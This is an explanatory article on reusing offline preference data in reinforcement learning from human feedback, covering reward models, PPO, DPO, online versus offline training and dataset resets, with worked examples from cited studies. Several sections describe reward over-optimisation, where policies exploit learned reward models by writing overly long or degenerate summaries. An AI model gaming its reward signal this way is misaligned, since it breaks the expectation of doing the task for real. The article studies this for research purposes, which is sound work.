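# Reusing offline preference data while training a policy in reinforcement learning from human feedback

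## Preference pairs, reward models and policy training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Most people can read two replies and pick the better one, even though it is hard to define a helpful reply or a good summary with a formula. RLHF turns many thousands of these choices into a training signal. The method became widely known with ChatGPT, but its roots are older. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces them to economics, philosophy and optimal control, as well as to recent machine learning.

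In the usual procedure, a laboratory collects human comparisons, fits a reward model to them, and then trains the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. This last stage does not use the comparisons directly. Lambert puts a small contract for human comparisons at about half a million dollars, with deliveries over some six weeks. That expense is a reason to ask whether the same data could also be used while the language model is training, and what might go wrong if it were.

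### How people compare answers

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the AI company Anthropic collected such pairs through a chat window. A crowdworker wrote a message, received two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and then continued the conversation. The interface also recorded how strongly the worker preferred that reply. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary labels of equal weight.

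Their helpfulness data came in three batches. The first held 44,000 comparisons of replies from an early model. The second held 52,000 comparisons of replies that an early scoring model had selected, usually from 16 candidates. The last held 22,000 comparisons of replies from models already trained with RLHF, which the team replaced about once a week. A single preference dataset can therefore mix the output of several quite different models.

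In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked contractors to rank four to nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

Preference labels are noisy. The contractors who labeled the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers. The labels are also purely relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct or even good, because the annotator only had to prefer it to the alternative. This matters for any method that imitates or continues chosen answers.

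Pairs that a team collects before policy training begins, and does not add to afterwards, form an offline preference dataset.

### From pairs to a reward model

To learn from the pairs one needs an assumption about how labels arise. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference:

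$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference counts, so adding five points to the reward of every answer to the same prompt changes no prediction. The model also cannot represent cyclic preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no assignment of rewards can reproduce that, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note in *The Importance of Online Data*.

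A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Builders usually take the language model itself and replace or extend its final layer so that the output is a single number. They then fit it by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the parameters that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. With $y^+$ for the chosen answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one, that amounts to minimising

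$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

A pair contributes a loss of 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point below.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, because each answer appeared in as many as eight pairs. They solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training item. They also trained reward models on some labellers and tested them on others. These models predicted 69.6% of the unseen labellers' choices, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training set. Labellers agree with each other at about the same rate, so there may have been little more for the models to learn from the data.

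### The objective, and PPO

The policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. It starts as a copy of the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a model that has already learned to imitate good answers through supervised fine-tuning. The standard objective rewards high scores and penalises distance from that starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

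The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how hard the penalty pulls the policy back. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for having it: the reward model is accurate only near the answers it has seen, and without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. (Work on reasoning models often does without it. Lambert observes that many adaptations of RLHF code for tasks with checkable answers turn the KL penalty off entirely.)

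This version of the KL, the reverse KL, averages over answers sampled from the policy. Song and colleagues stress that measuring or optimising it directly therefore requires new samples from the current policy. Swapping the two models inside the KL gives the forward KL, for which samples from the reference policy are enough.

The usual pipeline runs from supervised fine-tuning to the reward model to reinforcement learning, and the most common algorithm for the last stage has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO). One round of it goes like this:

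1. The current policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch. These are fresh, or on-policy, samples.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty, usually token by token. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which the model writes.)
3. A further network, the value function, estimates at each token what the final result will be. The amount by which the actual result beats the estimate is the advantage of that token.
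4. The optimiser makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, within limits.

The limits are what the word "proximal" refers to. Write $\rho$ for a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it, and $A$ for its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

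If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, for example, a good token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%. Lambert says one to four such steps per batch are common. The policy then generates new answers, and the old ones are no longer used.

Preference pairs influence the policy only through the reward model. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes policy training as proceeding "without ever using the offline preference dataset". For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. They also mixed pretraining text into the PPO updates to keep performance on standard language benchmarks from falling, but they did not mix in the preference pairs.

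### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to go from the pairs to a policy directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the fact that the objective above has a known solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

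It takes the reference policy and tilts it towards high-reward answers, more steeply when $\beta$ is small. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

For a single prompt, substituting this into the objective gives $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi_r$.

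As a recipe this is no help, because computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears twice and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi_r$ and applying maximum likelihood as before gives the DPO loss:

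$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In an example pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer, meaning that the policy now gives it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference policy does, and −1 for the rejected answer, or about 0.37 times. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, so the predicted preference is $\sigma(0.3)$, about 0.57, and the loss is $-\log 0.57$, about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, the prediction was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69, so the policy has learned only a little from this pair. To predict the label with 90% confidence, it would need log-ratios about 22 apart. Because a log-ratio is summed over all the tokens of an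 answer, that gap averages 0.22 per token if the answers are a hundred tokens long.

Each pair's gradient is weighted by how wrong the current prediction is. Here the weight is $1 - 0.57 = 0.43$, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same loss of 0.55, even though the policy would then have made both answers less likely than they were at the start.

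In theory, DPO and the PPO pipeline have the same optimal policy. They may not reach the same policy when trained on a finite, unbalanced dataset, and much of the debate over stored data depends on whether they do.

### Text generation as a sequence of states

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of states, with an action leading from each state to the next. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the answer so far reads "The capital is". If the model adds "Canberra", the next state is the same text with that word on the end. The current state and the action fully determine the next state, so the model doesn't need to learn how transitions work.

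Text generation is unusual in reinforcement learning because it is easy to return to an earlier point: the model is given the partial text and continues from there. A robot that has dropped a cup cannot go back to the moment before, and much of reinforcement learning theory accordingly assumes that every attempt starts from the beginning. Half of an answer that another model wrote a year ago works equally well as a starting point, and the only added computation is processing its tokens. Chang and colleagues point to the Go program AlphaGo as a case where restarting from arbitrary positions made a large difference in practice.

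Many papers use a coarser description that treats the whole answer as one action. Song and colleagues do this and consider it a reasonable simplification because the transitions are deterministic. But this description leaves out the intermediate states, so it cannot represent restarting from the middle of an answer.

### Offline and online, on-policy and off-policy

Offline data exists before policy training starts, and online data is produced during it. On-policy and off-policy describe the source of an answer rather than its timing. An answer is on-policy if the current policy wrote it, and off-policy if it came from anything else, such as an older version of the model, a different model or a person.

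Offline data is mostly off-policy, but there are exceptions, and online data can be off-policy too. If the reference policy wrote the stored answers, they are on-policy for the first update, when the policy and reference are still identical, and drift off-policy after that. PPO, an online method, becomes slightly off-policy after its first step on each batch, which is why its formula contains the ratio $\rho$. Lambert also records a looser usage, in which preference data counts as "on-policy" if it comes from the same family of models. Public datasets may not meet even this looser definition. When the model that wrote the stored answers is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fitting a reference policy to the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch.

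In the PPO pipeline, the policy generates new answers during training, but a reward model trained on old preference labels scores them. Bai and colleagues instead had people compare replies from the latest models in weekly rounds, which is less common and more expensive.

### Distribution shift, coverage and over-optimisation

Suppose the task is summarising forum posts, and the reference policy writes a short summary 70% of the time, a medium one 29% of the time and a very long one 1% of the time. Almost all the stored pairs whose answers differ in length then compare a short summary with a medium one, and people tend to prefer the medium one. A reward model could fit those labels well with the rule that longer is better. Policy training pushes towards high scores, and after a while the policy writes very long summaries 80% of the time.

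Distribution shift is the difference between the answers in the data and the answers the policy now writes. Here, very long summaries have gone from 1 in 100 to 80 in 100, so the reward model mostly scores a kind of text that was rare in its training data.

Coverage is how much probability the process that generated the data gives to the answers a policy would produce. The data here covers the new policy poorly, because that process gives only 1% probability to the kind of answer the policy writes 80% of the time. If the reference policy had never written a very long summary, the data would not cover such summaries at all, and collecting more pairs from the same source would not help. Shift need not be harmful. If the policy had shifted to writing only medium summaries, the data would still cover it well.

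Over-optimisation is the point past which answers get worse by the true standard as their scores under the learned objective rise. In the example, the reward model's scores keep rising as answers get longer, while readers lose patience.

In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained models converged on the greatest length allowed. Length explained less than half of the improvement. After correcting for it, the rate at which people preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries fell from 70% to 65%. The team then weakened the KL penalty to test how long the reward model would remain reliable, and the summaries eventually got worse. The summary of one post, in which a 28-year-old asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics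 reasons".

Measuring this properly takes a great many human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. The researchers fitted smaller reward models to its labels, optimised against those, and checked the results with the gold model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts that true quality first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell. The fitted curve has the form $d\,(a - b \log d)$, where $d$ is that square root and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and of its dataset. The setup is artificial but allows clean measurement, and the rise and fall match what OpenAI's labellers saw.

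Bai and colleagues used real labels to test whether a policy overfits to its reward model. They split their data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent gain was specific to its half of the pairs. If anything, the test understates the problem, because the same crowdworkers labelled both halves and any mistakes the halves shared would go undetected.

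One explanation for over-optimisation is distribution shift. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the reward model that best fits the first policy's answers is generally not the one that best fits a later policy's, so even unlimited labels on the original answers may not lead to the best policy. The argument holds only if the reward model cannot represent people's true preferences exactly, which is surely the case in practice. If the argument is right, updating the reward model during training should help. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), PPO did learn faster and generalise better when the reward model kept adapting to the policy's current answers.

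Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve describing overoptimization with a reward model also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 judging quality.

### Four uses for the stored pairs

Methods differ in how they use the stored pairs during policy training. DPO trains the policy on the pairs alone, while the PPO pipeline trains it only on fresh samples. With the dataset resets of Chang and colleagues, the policy continues from partway through a stored answer. The HyPO method of Song and colleagues uses both pairs and fresh samples in a single run, applying the DPO loss to the pairs and using the fresh samples to limit the KL divergence.

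## Training on stored pairs alone or on fresh samples alone

The main attraction of training on stored pairs alone is simplicity. DPO is ordinary supervised training and doesn't need PPO's reward model, value function or constant sampling, each of which adds computation and settings to tune. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes avoiding these complications as DPO's key advantage. Because the data stays fixed, a team can also monitor a DPO run on held-out pairs, as it would with any classifier.

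*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that DPO also uses the human labels directly, so there is no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. The same paper notes that DPO-type methods can overfit the dataset, can favour answers unlike any in it, and are sensitive to the quality of the pairs. Over-optimisation also occurs under DPO, so a separate reward model is not its only cause.

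By 2025 much of the published evidence favoured online training. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) gave three reasons to continue with offline methods. First, researchers had mostly compared online training with DPO and its close relatives, so a better offline loss might change the result. Second, many advocates of online training still use DPO or a similar loss on fresh samples, so improving these losses would help online training too. Third, offline training is simpler and may come with convergence guarantees, which suits prototypes and small budgets. The budget argument is the strongest because it holds even if offline training produces somewhat worse policies.

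Hu and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that if a reference policy is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, DPO cannot improve it on the poor prompts without making it worse on the good ones. The same holds for a family of losses that compare the two answers' probability ratios as DPO does. Their own loss, EXPO, avoids this problem. They tested one version of it on Llama-3-8B with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. After a correction for length, EXPO won 20.3% of the comparisons and DPO won 16.7%. Without the correction, they tied at 14.6%. Hu and colleagues compared only offline methods, so whether EXPO can match online training remains open.

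### How much depends on the pairs

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five open preference datasets by running DPO on each with the same settings and averaging the scores over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and code. The last row of the table shows a mixture they made from all five.

| Pairs used for DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
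|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 |

On Llama, the same algorithm gained less than 0.1 points from one dataset and about 6 from another.

Djuhera and colleagues also scored every pair with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements are presumably the reward model's own errors, and some pairs contain nearly identical answers. Still, a policy trained only on the pairs learns any mistakes they contain.

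For UltraMix, the team kept pairs with well-written prompts in which the reward model agreed with the label, and removed duplicates. The first version, with 170,000 pairs, did worse than TuluDPO on coding and instruction following. The team then added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs and 3,000 pairs with information-seeking or reasoning prompts. The final mixture is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and had the best average score on all eight models they tried, which ranged from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Some of the gain may come from fitting the mixture to the tests, because the team revised it after seeing its benchmark scores. The recipe also reintroduces a reward model, which the team used to select the pairs for DPO.

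### The puzzle of equal labels

A policy that trains on fresh samples gets feedback on the answers it currently writes. If the summariser in the earlier example drifts towards very long summaries, the reward model scores them immediately, though the scores may be wrong. DPO has hardly any stored pairs that could correct the drift.

In most reinforcement learning, the feedback on each attempt is new information about the world, but in RLHF it comes from a reward model fitted to the same pairs that DPO uses. If a team has 50,000 labelled pairs and its reward model scores a million new answers, those scores contain no human judgement beyond the original 50,000 labels. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with the data-processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing data can never add information about its source. On this reasoning,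 DPO ought to do at least as well as fitting a reward model and then training on fresh samples.

In practice, training on stored pairs alone tends to do worse than training on fresh samples. Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which online training came out ahead. They also mention reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which learned through on-policy reinforcement learning. Those models are less relevant to why online training does better on preference data, because when a program can check the answer to a problem, every sample brings new information.

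### Tang and colleagues' comparison

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, turned the puzzle into a set of experiments at Google DeepMind. They needed a loss that works on stored and fresh answers alike, which ruled out PPO, and chose identity preference optimisation (IPO). Like DPO, IPO looks at the gap $h$ between the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected answer:

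$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target for the gap is 5. A pair with log-ratios of +2 and −1 has a gap of 3 and a loss of 4, the same loss as a pair with a gap of 7. DPO's loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the gap widens. IPO's fixed target is meant to protect against overfitting.

The experiments used four open datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers.

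1. The team trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on the original labels. It stands in for human judgement in everything that follows.
2. The golden model relabelled all the stored pairs.
3. For offline training, a policy with 770 million parameters learned from the relabelled pairs through the IPO loss.
4. For online training, a smaller "proxy" preference model, also with 770 million parameters, learned from the same relabelled pairs. The policy then wrote two answers to each prompt, the proxy picked the better one, and the policy learned from this new pair through the same IPO loss.
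5. The golden model compared each policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline policy on 2,048 prompts.

Because online training uses more computation than offline training, the team compared policies at equal KL divergence from the reference policy, that is, when they had moved equally far from their starting point. They pooled offline results over several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, but used a single setting for online training.

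Both kinds of training led to over-optimisation as the KL divergence grew. But at the same KL divergence, online policies generally won more often, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations.

Online training may do better because its answers come from many successive versions of the policy and so cover a greater variety of text. To test this, researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy offline on the result. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected, apart from small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware. After shuffling, the policy did little better than one trained on the ordinary stored pairs, even though it had the same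 prompts, answers and labels as the online run. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where shuffled data came close to online results. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. Variety alone is therefore not enough, and it seems to matter that the policy learns from an answer at about the time when it would write that answer itself.

**Data quality.** Tang and colleagues tested whether the stored answers were too weak. They had fully trained online policies, which had high win rates, write both answers to every prompt, and the golden model labeled the pairs. Offline training on these much better answers improved only slightly on the reference policy. This result also contradicts the standard theory of IPO, which predicts a policy better than the one that wrote the data. The theory assumes that the data-writing policy gives some probability to every possible answer, and Tang and colleagues suspect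 that this assumption fails.

**Classification accuracy.** IPO and DPO turn a policy into a classifier of pairs, which ranks a pair correctly when $h$ is positive. The proxy preference models reached 70–90% accuracy on their training data, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. Online policies classified slightly under 50% of the stored pairs correctly, yet they wrote better answers than the offline policies, which classified 60–70% correctly.

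The likelihood of the chosen answers helps explain how this can happen. It fell during training in all the experiments, and fell most in offline training. The IPO loss, like DPO's, allows this as long as the likelihood of the rejected answer falls even more, and it does not control which other answers become more likely instead. An online policy is repeatedly trained on answers it is currently likely to write, so each update directly affects its output.

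To test whether comparing two answers was the problem, the team tried a simpler loss, Best-of-2, which fine-tunes the policy only on the better answer of each pair. Online training still did better, except on Chatbot Arena, where there was little difference. But with this loss, offline training on the shuffled online data did about as well as online training. Coverage therefore explains much more of the gap under Best-of-2 than under IPO.

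Policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters did better than the small ones, but the gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew. Training on shuffled online data caught up with online training faster on two of the three tasks tested, so larger policies may depend less on the order of the training answers.

Tang and colleagues built datasets from pairs of policies, drawn from the reference policy, an online policy after 800 steps, and one after 4,000 steps. Offline training worked best when the reference policy had written at least one answer in each pair. Making the two answers more different had no clear benefit. The original stored pairs were hard to beat, probably because the reference policy had learned from both answers in every pair and so wrote in a similar way. They conclude that offline methods need not fall behind if the data is kept fresh,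 although the training is then effectively online.

The study is limited because it used a model in place of human judges, trained policies that were small even for 2024, and did not examine how well they handle unfamiliar prompts. The proxy preference model may also have learned more than the policies from the same labels simply because it reads both answers together, while a policy has to assign a probability to each answer separately.

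### What a reward model can pass on

In an earlier, smaller study, *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, Li, Xu and Yu (2023) isolated one possible mechanism by comparing three ways of using the same preference pairs: DPO, a reward model that scores fresh answers to the same prompts, and a reward model that scores fresh answers to additional unlabeled prompts. They call everything beyond the stored prompt-and-answer pairs "out-of-preference data".

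Their analysis divides the shortfall from the best possible policy into errors. Let $\varepsilon_r$ be the error of the learned reward, $\varepsilon_s$ the error from seeing only a sample of prompts, and $\varepsilon_a$ the error from seeing only a sample of answers. Then, with no KL penalty,

$$\text{shortfall with fresh answers} \le 2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s, \qquad \text{shortfall with stored answers} \le 2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s + 2\varepsilon_a$$

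Fresh answers remove $\varepsilon_a$ and additional prompts reduce $\varepsilon_s$, but only more labels can reduce $\varepsilon_r$. These are upper limits on the shortfall, so DPO may do worse, but they don't prove that it will.

The experiments were toy problems. In the linear task, the "prompt" was a number between 0 and 1, there were four possible answers, and the methods had only 20 labelled pairs. The neural task had 50-dimensional prompts, ten possible answers and 50 pairs. The table gives each method's shortfall, so lower is better.

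| Task | DPO | Fresh answers | Fresh answers and ten times as many prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same features for reward and policy | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural network | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

In the linear task with different features, DPO stayed close to the best policy for prompts near those in the data but not for other prompts. The reward model had learned a pattern that held across all prompts, and the policy could learn that pattern from the reward model's scores on new answers. Li and colleagues calculated the average over all answers exactly, which is possible with four or ten answers but not with a language model.

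Li and colleagues measured only a small difference between the methods in the linear task with shared features, where the reward and the policy can express exactly the same preferences. Swamy and colleagues prove that there should be no difference in idealised conditions. Their proof assumes that every reward function available to the reward model corresponds to some policy, and vice versa, and that training finds the exact optimum. The reward model that best fits the pairs then corresponds to the policy that DPO would find, and reinforcement learning converts one into the other. With a reference policy in the objective, the theorem also requires that the network can represent the best policies. The result holds regardless of the number of pairs or how well they cover the possible answers. If the theorem applies to this task, the small difference probably comes from imperfect optimisation.

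*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) examines the case where the policy network is too limited to express the best policy. Reinforcement learning with a good reward model still finds the best policy the network can express. DPO may not, even when run on fresh samples. This result agrees with the much larger differences in the toy problems where reward and policy used different features. It is less clear that it explains results with language models, where the reward model and policy are usually almost the same network.

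### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues tested this case directly on the summarisation task, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same pairs. The reward model scored one answer at a time, without the advantage that Tang and colleagues' proxy had. Offline and online training both used the DPO loss with the same settings. In online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new pair.

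Online training beat offline training by 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the judge, although the theorem implies that the two should tie. The gap hardly changed with smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new labels. A second pass of offline DPO over the pairs, with the same number of training steps, helped less.

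Song and colleagues attribute part of the difference between online and offline training to coverage and to DPO's weaker control of the KL divergence, but in these experiments both versions had the same regulariser. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that additional samples make optimisation easier even if they carry no new information. This result seems to conflict with the neural task of Li and colleagues, where more prompts helped a lot. The difference in scale is the likely reason, since the toy problem began with 50 prompts and the summarisation data has more than 90,000 pairs. Online training also did not depend on a varied dataset, since it still improved the offline policy when the reference policy had written all the answers.

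The reward models predicted held-out labels more accurately than policies trained on the same pairs, and they were better at picking out the best of many new summaries. Swamy and colleagues think this is because judging is a simpler task than writing. They compare it to a maze, where checking that a route reaches the exit without passing through a wall is easier than knowing which way to turn at every junction. A language model has to make a choice at every token, and the value of each choice depends on all the ways the answer could continue, while a reward model only has to assess the finished text. DPO has no separate reward model, so it must learn the harder function directly from the pairs.

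This would resolve the puzzle without any new information. The reward model finds a fairly simple rule that explains the labels, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are good by some simple rule. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the pairs equally well for complicated reasons. The argument assumes that large networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complex ones, which Swamy and colleagues take from other deep learning research and don't test themselves.

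They did test two consequences. If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should do. Indeed, reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as ones of equal size. And if the advantage of online training comes from judging being easier, it should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. They tried this in two ways:

- They asked for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge. Online training improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most.
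- They replaced the usual preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human summary. To judge by this standard one would have to know the human summary, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it out. Online training brought no improvement, while a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

Both results fit the explanation, but each could have another cause. With two-word summaries, the stored pairs can cover much more of what a policy might write, so better coverage could also explain the smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has to estimate similarity to a reference text that is not in its input. If its estimates are poor, online training would fail for that reason alone. The evidence for the explanation is good, but it comes from a single task, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against it than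 against the alternatives.

Hu and colleagues' objection also applies to these experiments, and they cite Swamy and colleagues among the work that tested only DPO and its relatives. Tang and colleagues' results with Best-of-2 partly answer the objection, because that loss lies outside the family that Hu and colleagues criticise and online training still mostly did better. None of these studies compared EXPO on stored and fresh answers. The evidence is also limited by the models tested, since the controlled comparisons with equal labels used T5 models with up to 11 billion parameters and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. The studies by Djuhera and Hu and their colleagues used the newer Llama and Qwen models, but only with offline training, so they show how much better pairs or a better loss can improve offline training, but not whether the gap with online training persists.

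## Starting new samples from the middle of stored answers

A dataset reset combines stored and fresh text in a single answer. The stored beginning may come from a person or a much older model, but the current policy generates the rest. Using text from the current policy seemed to matter in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Chang and colleagues built Dataset Reset Policy Optimization (DR-PO) around these resets. It changes only where samples start, so a team can keep its reward model, KL penalty and PPO code.

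### Ten right choices

Suppose a good answer requires ten right choices in a row, and the policy makes each one correctly with probability one half. Starting from the prompt, it writes a good answer once in 1,024 attempts on average. Nearly every attempt fails, so the policy has very little to learn from. If it starts partway through a stored answer, after eight right choices, it needs only two more and succeeds one time in four.

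The policy can then work backwards. Once it reliably gets the last two choices right, it also succeeds one time in four when it starts after six right choices, and so on back to the prompt. DR-PO cuts stored answers at random instead of moving the cut back in stages, but this still helps. If the stored answer is right throughout and the cut is equally likely to leave any number of choices from one to ten, the policy initially succeeds about one time in ten on average.

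This depends on the stored answer being correct up to the cut. If the untrained policy had written the stored answers, only one in 256 would begin with eight correct choices, and a quarter of the continuations from those would succeed. The overall success rate would again be one in 1,024. So at the start of training, random resets raise the success rate only if the stored answers are better than the policy's own.

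Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, proves that starting from partial sequences can require far fewer samples. In Rege's construction, a language model slightly favours one hidden sequence of tokens, and after any wrong token its predictions give no further information about that sequence. Suppose the sequence has 100 tokens, with two options at each step, and the right one has a probability of 60%. A learner that always starts from the prompt needs at least 3 × 10²¹ samples to identify just the last token with two-thirds reliability. A learner that can return to a partial sequence and sample the next token there can recover the whole sequence with 95% reliability from about 38,000 next-token samples.

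The first learner would still fail if it could see the model's full next-token probabilities along every sampled path, because its samples almost never reach the end of the hidden sequence. Rege also proves an exponential gap for the standard objective with a reward and a KL penalty. These are worst cases, built to make returning to partial sequences valuable. The learner that returns to them builds them itself, one token at a time, and uses no stored answers.

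### Earlier resets and PPO++

Reinforcement learning researchers have long used resets where a simulator allows them. According to *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the hard part may be knowing which states are worth revisiting. In 2002, Kakade and Langford gave one answer with conservative policy iteration, which starts from a varied set of states that includes those a good policy would visit. In 2018, Salimans and Chen trained an agent on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge by starting it near the end of a single human demonstration and gradually moving the start back, much as in the ten-choice example.

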